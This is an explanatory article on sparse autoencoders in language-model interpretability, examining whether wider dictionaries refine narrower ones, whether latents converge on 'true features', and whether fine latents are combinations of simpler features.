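# Sparse autoencoder features as a coarse summary of finer features, and the limits of that picture

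## What does it mean to call a sparse autoencoder's features a summary?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from internal quantities like these, and one of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a second, simpler network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary, which it learns from examples. Researchers hope that a person can interpret each entry on its own, so that one might represent Arabic script and another DNA sequences.

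Whoever trains an SAE must choose how many entries its dictionary will have, and dictionaries of different sizes contain different entries. To explain how these dictionaries relate to one another, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic conjectured in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) that a network has many fine-grained "true features" and that a small dictionary is a coarse summary of them. Other researchers have since criticized some parts of this account and defended others. The account is hard to assess partly because it combines claims that can be true or false separately.

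### Features as directions, and superposition

The individual entries of an activation vector, which in some layers are the outputs of single neurons, are a poor place to look for meaning. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

An activation vector with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) works from the hypothesis that each feature of the input has its own direction in that space. Under this hypothesis, if two features with directions w₁ and w₂ are present with strengths f₁ and f₂, the activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector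 for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model could presumably use far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store the extra features in superposition, as overlapping directions. Many can fit because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. However, reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. In one of their experiments, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs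 pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an even smaller case. Two features, each either on or off, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first is on, and a negative h means that the second is. This rule fails only when both are on, because h is then zero, just as it is when both are off. If each is on independently with probability 0.01, that happens on about one in ten thousand inputs. Recovering features from superposition takes a nonlinear rule like this one, which treats positive and negative values of h differently. A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

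### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE attempts that recovery in two steps. Its encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

where x is the activation vector, W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets. ReLU is the nonlinear part: it replaces every negative number with zero. The output f(x) is a list of m numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from that list:

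x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_m(x) d_m

Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a rule for when it fires and a decoder direction dᵢ that it adds when it does. The number of latents, m, is the SAE's width, or dictionary size. Calling an entry a "latent" rather than a "feature" leaves open whether it matches a feature of the model.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

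loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the amount of latent activity, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for less activity. The most direct choice for S would be L0, the number of latents active on the input, but L0 changes only in whole steps and so gives training no useful gradient. Bricken and colleagues therefore used L1, the sum of the latents' activation sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the side effects of this substitution. L1 makes latents fire more weakly than accurate reconstruction requires. Training can also lower L1 by halving an activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction, which changes nothing else. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length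 1. Some later designs do not use L1. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues applied their SAEs to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and widths from 512 to 131,072. To compare latents from two such dictionaries, a researcher can take the cosine similarity of their decoder directions,

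cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular hidden structure is a separate matter. Nothing in the loss refers to the model's own features, so a low loss does not establish what the latents are. The 2023 conjecture is a proposal about what they are.

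### The conjecture

As Bricken and colleagues widened the dictionary, latents appeared in larger groups of similar ones. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), and the next had three. They named this feature splitting. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if its dictionary had no size limit, and that many of these features come in clusters. (Dictionary learning methods, including SAEs, express data through a few entries from a learned list.) The model holds the similar features in a cluster in very tight superposition, so their directions nearly coincide. A dictionary with too few entries cannot give each feature its own latent, so its latents cover roughly the same features but are "somewhat less specific".

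The paper argues that similar features have nearly the same direction because they do nearly the same job. A feature that fires on a full stop should make the model predict a space and then a capital letter. If the model has several such features, for full stops in different kinds of text, they must all push its later computation the same way, and the easiest way to do that is to produce similar neuron activity. This revised an earlier view drawn from toy models, in which features mostly repelled one another and spread out evenly.

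The conjecture contains two claims. The refinement claim is that the latents of a wider SAE are finer versions of the latents of a narrower one. Researchers can test this by training two SAEs of different widths and comparing their latents. The convergence claim is that, as the width grows, the dictionary approaches one particular set of true features. Nobody can train an SAE of unlimited width, so the evidence for this claim has to come from theory and from trends across finite widths.

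Neither claim implies the other. Suppose the values of some feature form a curve in activation space, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can approximate the curve with a handful of directions or with a thousand. Every wider dictionary would then refine the narrower ones, but there would be no final list of features. Bricken and colleagues wondered whether this explained the continued splitting in their own data.

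A small dictionary can also be an incomplete list of the true features rather than a coarse summary of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that activation vectors are exact sparse combinations of a fixed set of "atomic" features. It proves that if these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary reproduces the vectors as economically, so there is one true set to converge on. In this theory, an undersized dictionary with suitably chosen sparsity approximately recovers the features most prevalent in the training data and omits the rest. Widening the dictionary adds more of the missing features. Under the 2023 conjecture, a small dictionary would instead cover the whole set in less detail.

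*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If so, the finer latents might exist because of the training objective and be combinations of simpler features.

Bricken and colleagues concluded from this picture that finding the "correct number of features" matters less than one would think, since the wrong width still gives a coarser or finer view of the same things. A narrow dictionary can therefore serve as an overview when a full list of the model's features would take too much compute to find. They estimated that an SAE with a hundred latents per neuron, for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. The picture could also explain two oddities in their dictionaries. Some latents fired on every occurrence of a single token, which seemed a waste of the layer's capacity, but each of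 these could be many context-specific features collapsed into one. Other latents seemed redundant, but these could be the products of a split that the researchers had not yet understood.

The practical consequences depend only on the refinement claim. An investigator can get an overview without a final list of features, as long as the fine features in each group lie close together. The authors allowed that, on some of the theories open to them, there is no well-defined number of features.

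### How much one latent can keep of three features

A small calculation shows how much that closeness matters. Suppose a model has three equally frequent features that never occur together. Their directions have length 1, and each pair has cosine similarity c. An SAE has only one latent to cover all three.

If c is positive, the single direction that reconstructs the three best, leaving the sparsity penalty aside, lies along their mean, (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3. By symmetry the three directions all have the same projection onto it, and the squared length of that projection works out as

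(1 + 2c) / 3

This is the share of the squared length that the latent keeps, and the rest is reconstruction error. With c = 0.9 the share is 2.8/3, or about 93%, and each feature lies about 15 degrees from the merged direction. With c = 0.1 it is 1.2/3, or 40%, and the angle is about 51 degrees. One latent can therefore represent all three features with little error in the tight cluster, but in the loose cluster its direction isn't close to any of them.

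The gap between similar and dissimilar features widens as the group grows. For n features with pairwise cosine c, the share that one latent keeps is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, which approaches c as n grows. A latent covering a hundred features keeps 90% if their pairwise cosine is 0.9, but 11% if it is 0.1.

If the SAE now has three latents for the three features, it can match each feature exactly. Only one latent is active at a time, because the features never occur together. The error therefore falls to zero while L0 stays at 1, so we should expect an SAE to split a cluster of mutually exclusive features as soon as it has spare latents.

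Instead of merging the three features, an SAE with a single latent can reserve it for one feature and ignore the other two. This keeps everything a third of the time and nothing otherwise, or 33% overall. Merging keeps far more when c = 0.9 (93%), but only slightly more when c = 0.1 (40%). When the gap is that small, the sparsity penalty can make reserving the latent the better option, because a merged latent incurs the penalty on all three features and a reserved latent on only one. With an L1 penalty and c = 0.1, reserving the latent gives the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.26. With c = 0.9, λ must exceed about 1.8, which is close to the value of 2 at which no latent would fire at all. The same training procedure can therefore behave as Bricken and colleagues describe where features are tightly clustered, and more as Peng and colleagues describe where they are not.

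The 93% figure can overstate how much the merged latent preserves. The latent rebuilds the same vector, up to its strength, whichever of the three features was present, so the lost information is exactly what distinguished them. Squared length is also a poor guide to what the model needs. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on a component that made up only 6 to 7% of the variance of the vectors representing various concepts. When the experimenters replaced one concept's component with a second concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder had this effect in only 5%. The survey found no independent replication, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reconstruction with 93% of the squared length keeps the same share of the meaning.

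### Three things "true feature" can mean

Bricken and colleagues put "true features" in quotation marks and defined the phrase only through the imagined unlimited dictionary. Elhage and colleagues had already found "feature" itself hard to define. Defining it as any function of the input would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, while defining it as a property that humans understand would exclude anything a model has discovered and people have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular. Usage is still unsettled, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary entries and circuit components among the things that researchers have called features.

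In arguments about SAEs, "true feature" has at least three meanings. It can mean a direction that the model computes with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature roughly this way, as a structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the direction. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the contribution of their Arabic-script latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, which is good evidence that the latent is a true feature in this sense. However, a successful intervention does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of the concept.

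"Feature" can also mean a factor that generated the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built artificial activation vectors from sparse combinations of them, and tested whether SAEs could recover the directions. The researchers had a list of the true features because they had generated the data themselves, but no such list exists for a real language model.

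The remaining option is to define true features as the conjecture's own wording does, as whatever an unlimited dictionary would return. This definition depends on the method as well as the model, since a different penalty, λ or training text might lead to a different limit. It also leaves the convergence claim with little content, because if true features are by definition whatever the limit contains, then saying that SAEs converge on them means only that a limit exists.

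Features can be a summary in one of these senses but not another, as a control experiment by Bricken and colleagues suggests. They trained a dictionary on a version of their model with randomised weights. Many of its latents fired only on one particular token, and did so more cleanly than the single-token latents from the trained model. These latents track something real in the text, and a larger dictionary might well return more of them, but a network with random weights has not learned to use them. Bricken and colleagues took the result to be consistent with the hypothesis that dictionary learning can pick up features of the dataset instead of the model's representations. Shi and colleagues make the corresponding distinction in their scale of evidence, which puts recovering the directions that generated the activations and showing by intervention that the model uses them at separate levels.

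Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They leaned towards the first view because similar latents had appeared in two separately trained models.

Leask and colleagues make the strong version of the idea more precise. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no member divides into smaller parts). They read the 2023 conjecture as claiming that a large enough SAE would find canonical units. That is slightly stronger than the claim in the passage on feature splitting, which does not mention indivisibility, although the 2023 paper does refer elsewhere to a basic set of directions from which more complex ones can be built. Later sections test the three properties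 separately, because a dictionary can have one and lack another. Two training runs that return different latents count against uniqueness. Information in the activation vectors that no latent carries counts against completeness, and a latent that breaks down into simpler ones is not atomic.

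## What happens to the features when the dictionary is widened?

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in a one-layer transformer, which was small enough for them to examine individual latents closely. Transformers are the standard architecture for language models. In this one, an attention block moves information between tokens, and an MLP block then processes each token separately. The MLP block's 512 neurons supplied the activation vectors. The splitting examples come from three of their dictionaries: A/0 with 512 latents, A/1 with 4,096 and A/2 with 16,384.

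In a one-layer model, the MLP block is the last step before the output, so the effect of each latent is easy to read. Each latent has a logit weight for every token in the vocabulary, which measures how much the latent raises or lowers the model's score for that token as the next one. Researchers can therefore check whether a fine latent differs from a broad one in its effect on the model's predictions, as well as in when it fires.

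### One base64 latent becomes three

A/0 had a single latent that seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings, which look like random mixtures of letters and digits. A/1 had three base64 latents, which each fired on some of the tokens and together seemed to cover them all. A/2 had many more. All three latents in A/1 predicted plausible continuations, such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp".

Two of the three latents were easy to interpret. One fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. They raised the scores of largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent had much lower logit weights for digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It keeps neighbouring digits together, so "89" is never split into "8" and "9". Even in a random base64 string, the model can therefore predict that the token after a digit token will not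 be a digit. The split separates cases that call for different predictions, as well as sorting the text more finely.

The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg". Four base64 characters encode three bytes, and "ICAg" encodes three spaces, so this token encodes six. This suggested that the latent might fire on base64 that encodes ASCII text (plain English letters, digits and punctuation) and not on base64 that encodes other kinds of data. To test this, the researchers decoded the examples that activated it most. A fragment of a longer string may start partway through a group of four characters, so they looked for the substring that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters. The top examples for this latent contained substrings that decode as ASCII, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents did.

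This is close to the best single case for the refinement claim. Together the three latents cover what the old one did, each is more specific, and nobody was looking for a distinction between kinds of base64. The ASCII test relies on the strongest examples, so it provides less evidence about strings on which the latent fires weakly. The three latents also don't divide base64 by a single criterion, since a string that encodes text is itself made up of letters and digits.

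### "The" in mathematical prose, and the letter P

A/0 had three latents for tokens in technical writing. One of them fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, and also on words like "this" and "special" when a noun phrase was due to follow. A/2 had versions of it for particular subjects, and these favoured different next words:

| Latent | Dictionary width | Next words it favours |
|---|---|---|
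| "the" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Other fine latents separated "the" from "a", which precede slightly different sets of nouns. The subject-specific latents predicted different words, which suggests that these distinctions were already present in the model and that the broad latent blurred them. If those latents had all favoured "denominator" and "theorem", we might suspect that they were only tracking the topic of the text.

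Bricken and colleagues explain the single-token latents in the same way, as collapsed features. One of these latents fired on every " P" that begins a longer word, as in " P" + "attern". If only the current token matters, the model can learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without using the MLP block. But in the wider dictionaries they found many " P" latents, each of which fired in different contexts and had a different effect on the output.

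The evidence here is weaker than for base64, because the researchers picked the finer " P" latents by hand rather than with a measure of similarity. The control experiment with randomised weights also complicates the interpretation, because it suggests that an SAE can produce such latents even when there are no trained, context-specific features to collapse.

### Which latents belong together?

Researchers need a rule for matching latents from different dictionaries before they can claim that a fine latent is a version of a broad one. Bricken and colleagues first compared decoder directions. They plotted the directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 on one plane with UMAP, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The base64 and Arabic-script latents formed tight clusters.

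For the technical-writing latents they compared activations instead. Let f(t) and g(t) be the activations of two latents on token t. Over any set of tokens T, the cosine similarity of the two is

cos_T(f, g) = Σ f(t)g(t) / √(Σ f(t)² · Σ g(t)²)

where each sum runs over the tokens in T. The researchers computed this once over the tokens on which f fires and once over the tokens on which g fires, and took the larger value. This is the masked cosine similarity. They drew a link between two latents if it exceeded about 0.4.

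An example shows why the masking is needed. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a fine latent fires with strength 1 on 10 of those and nowhere else. The fine latent is a perfect refinement of the broad one, but their cosine over all tokens is only 10/√(100 · 10), or about 0.32. Over the 10 tokens where the fine latent fires, it is 1. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule for an ideal split, in which the fine latents divide a broad latent's inputs among them and copy its activation. The unmasked similarity between the broad latent and a fine one is √s, where s is the fine latent's share of the total squared activation. With a threshold of 0.4, an unmasked measure would therefore miss every fine latent whose share is below 16%.

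However, masking can give unrelated latents a high score. A latent that fired with equal strength on every token in the corpus would score 1 with any other latent whose activations were even. The measure is also symmetric, so a link does not show which latent is broader. The threshold of 0.4 has no theoretical basis. Bricken and colleagues chose it to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of the richness of the splitting.

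Matching latents by activations and by direction can give opposite results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activation vectors exactly. The ideal split is an example of the first case, since its fine latents all share one direction and no two are ever active at once. A convincing case of refinement therefore needs both kinds of similarity, and preferably a related effect on the output.

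### The links do not form a tree

Bricken and colleagues drew a graph in which latents at one width both split and merged to form the latents at the next. Some fine latents therefore had several broad parents, unlike in the tree that the word "splitting" suggests, where each has only one.

Another of their observations suggests why the features don't form a tree. In narrow dictionaries, they often saw latents for a token in any context, or for a context regardless of the token. In wider dictionaries, these gave way to latents for a particular token in a particular context. A latent for " P" in mathematical text would be a finer version of both a " P" latent and a mathematics latent, but each node in a tree can have only one parent.

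*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a more recent case from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers trained a dictionary with several levels of detail, using a method that lets a latent have more than one parent. One latent had three parents, which were all active together on over 90% of the tokens where the child fired. Only about 11%, 38% and 5% of the parents' own activations coincided with the child's, so each parent was much broader than the child, and only the three together came close to picking it out. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern across separate dictionaries, whereas these links lie within a single dictionary. A method built to find multiple parents may also find them more readily than another would.

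A narrow dictionary can still summarize a wider one if a fine latent in the wider dictionary is linked to several latents in the narrow one. The narrow latents would then act like overlapping tags. But it is unclear whether such a fine latent is a single feature or just a combination of its parents.

### Dictionaries with millions of latents

In 2023 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on anything much bigger than a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activation vectors from halfway through the model, in the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Their three dictionaries had 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions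 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

Many of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 12 times as many live ones.

A "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary also split, into two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M, all close to the original in direction but more specific. Over longer distances, too, the distance between directions tracked how related the concepts were. The closest neighbours of a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent included latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite farther away, and tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye farther still.

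Other latents in the wider dictionaries filled gaps in the smaller ones instead of refining existing latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a group of earthquake latents in the 4M and 34M dictionaries that had no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the 1M dictionary, where even the nearest latents seemed unrelated. Leask and colleagues likewise sort the latents of wider dictionaries into novel and redundant ones.

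Most of these examples rely on short labels, which can make a latent look more precise than it is. A forum commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming latents after the examples that activate them most, and argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent fires mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report a milder problem. The latent's strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments and tourist attractions. They add that the strongest activations matter most for the model's behaviour. Eleven latents with distinct labels may still overlap a good deal when they fire weakly, so counting labels could overstate how cleanly the "San Francisco" latent split.

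### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the 34M dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. To find out which concepts get a latent, the researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). For each concept, they gave the model a phrase containing it and noted the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

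The best predictor was how often the concept's name occurs in the training text. Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, and those it mentions rarely or never did not. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

The 1M dictionary had about a million live latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention in a million tokens. The 34M dictionary had about 12 million live latents, and its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

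This regularity is perhaps the most useful quantitative result on widening, because it gives an estimate of the width at which a concept will appear. It does not settle what happens to concepts below the frequency threshold. On the summary picture, a broader latent, perhaps one for London, covers a borough that lacks its own. On the theory of Peng and colleagues, described earlier, the dictionary omits rare concepts. Either would produce a frequency threshold, because the search was only for dedicated latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* adds another possibility, that several broad latents identify the concept jointly, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

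The researchers also could not tell whether the threshold depends on how often an element appears in Sonnet's training data or in the SAE's, because the two mixtures were very similar. A rare element might lack a latent because Sonnet represents it poorly or because the SAE's training data contained too few examples of it.

### Latents matched to their nearest neighbours

Researchers selected the examples so far. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead matched every latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. They used text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole document) of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Their main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents.

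Some latents hardly changed as the dictionary widened. One for O-type stars appeared once in each of the three dictionaries, with cosine similarities above 0.98. With 16 latents active per abstract, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 latents in the smallest dictionary had matches above 0.95 in both larger ones. Other latents split as expected. All three dictionaries had a general latent for periodicity in astronomical data, and the largest added more specific ones nearby, such as "Quasiperiodic oscillations in blazars". Widening can therefore add specific latents without removing the general one.

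Some of the matches were spurious. In the largest dictionary, latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models (a kind of cosmological model) and Lyman-break galaxies both had "Luminous Blue Variables", a class of stars, as their nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionaries. The subjects are unrelated, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the link comes from the abbreviations LTB, LBG and LBV. They conclude that the smaller dictionaries had no latent for any relevant broader concept. A nearest-neighbour search always returns exactly one match, so it assigns a parent even to a latent that has none, and it cannot show the merging that Bricken and colleagues saw.

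The authors also checked whether the matches were consistent. If latents split cleanly at each step, tracing a latent from the smallest dictionary to the largest should give the same descendants whether or not the trace goes through the middle dictionary. The two sets of descendants agreed perfectly for some latents, but nearly all of those sets had three members or fewer. For the rest, the overlap was generally between 0 and 0.6. Some of this inconsistency may not come from widening, because the three dictionaries also differed in how many latents could be active at once (16, 32 and 64). O'Neill and colleagues found that raising this number makes dictionaries less alike even at a fixed width.

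Peng and colleagues ran a stricter check on three labelled hierarchies, including one of word prefixes and one of cities, where the broad and fine categories were known in advance. They scored how well the best latents picked out each category using F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the category's cases on which it fires. Average scores generally rose with width at every level and were highest at 65K or 131K latents. Wider dictionaries also recovered more parents together with their children. In a 131K dictionary, they extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs, with lineages such as "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns / rosti".

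Progress was not steady for every category. The score for words beginning with "a" fell as the dictionary grew, then rose again at the largest sizes. Someone who compared only the smaller dictionaries would have concluded that widening destroys the broad feature.

*Med-SegLens* (2026) reports a similar trade-off outside language, in a model that outlines regions in medical images. The narrowest SAEs had broad latents that were hard to interpret, and the widest had more splitting and many more dead latents. The researchers preferred the middle width.

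The refinement claim has good support as a general tendency. Wider dictionaries usually contain more specific latents, and many of these are recognisable versions of broader ones. The earthquake latents and the Lyman-break galaxies are counterexamples to the stronger claim that every fine latent has a coarse counterpart. None of these studies measures what fraction of a wide dictionary's latents are true refinements, which would depend on the rule used to match fine latents to coarse ones.

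### More latents at every width

If dictionaries converge on one set of features, splitting should eventually stop. It has not stopped in the counts above, where base64 went from one latent to three to many more, and San Francisco from one to two to eleven. But three widths are too few to show a trend, and a large but finite set of features would produce the same early growth as a feature manifold, which an SAE can keep dividing as long as it has spare latents.

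The frequency threshold doesn't help locate an end point. It implies that each tenfold increase in live latents adds concepts about ten times rarer, and text contains concepts far rarer than any dictionary trained so far would reach. If the process did stop, it might be because the training text had no more examples rather than because the model had no more features.

Finer latents can also correspond less closely to anything the model seems to use. Shi and colleagues describe such a case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, one of whom gives something to the other. Which name comes first is an attribute with only two values, but the SAE spread it over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no discernible theme, and the sets barely overlapped. The survey suggests intervening on such latents to test whether they play distinct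 roles in the model. If they don't, the broad description was better, and widening the dictionary led away from the true feature.

A model may still have a broad feature after the corresponding latent disappears from a wider dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that dictionary learning splits hierarchies whether or not the model has the broad feature. If this is right, a model could have both a general base64 feature and the specific ones, while a wide SAE returned only the specific ones. Even an unlimited dictionary might then settle on a stable list of latents that omits one of the model's own features.

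## Are the finer features basic units or combinations of simpler ones?

If the 2023 conjecture is right, a latent for "the" in topology is close to one of the model's own features, and the broader latent for "the" in mathematical prose summarizes several of them. In February 2024, Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* proposed nearly the opposite. The model might have one feature for the token "the" and another for topology, and an SAE could still learn a single latent for the pair, because firing one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than firing two. On this composition account, many fine latents are combinations of simpler features, and widening the dictionary mostly adds more combinations.

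Till wants a true feature to be a direction that encodes one reasonably clear quantity, to play a causal role in the model, and to be atomic, meaning that adding two true features does not automatically produce a third. The dispute is about atomicity, because a direction for the word "the" in topology texts could easily meet the other two conditions. A person can label it, and changing it would alter the model's predictions in a sensible way.

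### Combinations also cluster and split

Suppose the model has four features at right angles to one another: the token "the", mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra. Till expects a narrow SAE to learn a latent for "the" plus mathematical prose, because that pair occurs often, across every branch of mathematics. A wider SAE has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" plus mathematical prose plus either topology or abstract algebra.

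If the features in each combination are equally strong, the topology and algebra latents have a cosine similarity of 2/3 with each other and about 0.82 with the broad latent. They cluster around the broad latent even though none of the underlying features overlap. The average of ten such latents, each for a different branch of mathematics, has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the broad one. A narrow dictionary would summarize a wide one here too, because its latents contain the underlying features that the finer latents share.

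So most of the examples of splitting described so far fit both accounts. The three base64 latents could be three features in a tight cluster, or each could combine a base64 feature with a feature for letters, digits or encoded text.

### What a combined latent saves

Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions d₁ and d₂, and both are present with strength 1. If each feature has its own latent, L0 and L1 are both 2. A single combined latent with direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, which reduces L0 to 1 and L1 to √2, or about 1.41. There is no reconstruction error in either case.

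Suppose an SAE has three latents to represent three such features. Features 1 and 2 occur together on 20% of inputs, and sometimes separately. Feature 3 always occurs alone. The SAE can learn one latent per feature, or it can ignore feature 3 and learn latents for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, and the two together.

With λ = 0.1, the combined latent saves 0.1 × (2 − √2), or about 0.059, whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. Averaged over all inputs, this is about 0.0117. When feature 3 occurs, the SAE without a latent for it has a squared error of 1, while the other SAE pays a penalty of only 0.1, a difference of 0.9. The combination therefore gives the lower loss if feature 3 occurs on less than 0.0117/0.9, or about 1.3%, of inputs. (Allowing for the weaker activations that L1 causes lowers the threshold to about 1.2%.) In general, if features 1 and 2 occur together on a share q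 of inputs, the threshold is

qλ(2 − √2) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.01, feature 3 loses its latent only if it occurs on less than about 0.12% of inputs, but a penalty that weak may leave too many latents active. Till doubts that any value of λ avoids both problems, because Bricken and colleagues saw splitting across the values they tried.

The threshold also shrinks with q, so an SAE gains little by combining features that almost never occur together. This fits a result by Cui and colleagues (2026), reviewed in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, that SAEs can recover extremely sparse features if no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

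The combined latent improves sparsity only if the latents for features 1 and 2 switch off when both features are present. An encoder can do this by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features. When each strength is either 0 or 1, exactly one of these is positive on any input that contains either feature. But if feature 1 occurs alone with strength 2, the combined latent also fires, even though feature 2 is absent. The incentive to combine features is therefore clearest when their strengths vary little.

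A fourth latent would let the SAE keep the combination and also represent feature 3. But if features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the SAE might use the extra latent for a second mixture of them. Till expects a real model to have so many common mixtures that even a wide dictionary would lack some rare features.

### Six latents or nine

Lewis Smith, in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes using three colours (red, blue and green) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square). Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead give each coloured shape its own latent, so that only one is active at a time.

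The number of combinations grows quickly. Four attributes with ten values each give 40 simple features and 10,000 combinations. Smith compares a dictionary of combinations to the number system of Funes, a Borges character who gives every number its own name. Each name identifies its number exactly but doesn't show that numbers are made of digits.

This example is a problem for the convergence claim. The nine-latent dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly with the lowest possible L0, so wider dictionaries could converge on it, at least when every colour and shape has a fixed strength. The resulting features would be stable, complete and interpretable, but they would differ from the ones the model uses.

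### Where the accounts differ

If finer features are combinations of simpler ones, the direction for "the" in topology should be roughly a weighted sum of two or more directions that also appear elsewhere. The difference between the directions for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra should then be about the same as the difference between those for "a" in topology and "a" in algebra. Till suggests checking such sums, and argues that if they hold across many groups, splitting is probably an artefact of SAEs. Leask and colleagues later tested for shared parts on a large scale by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first.

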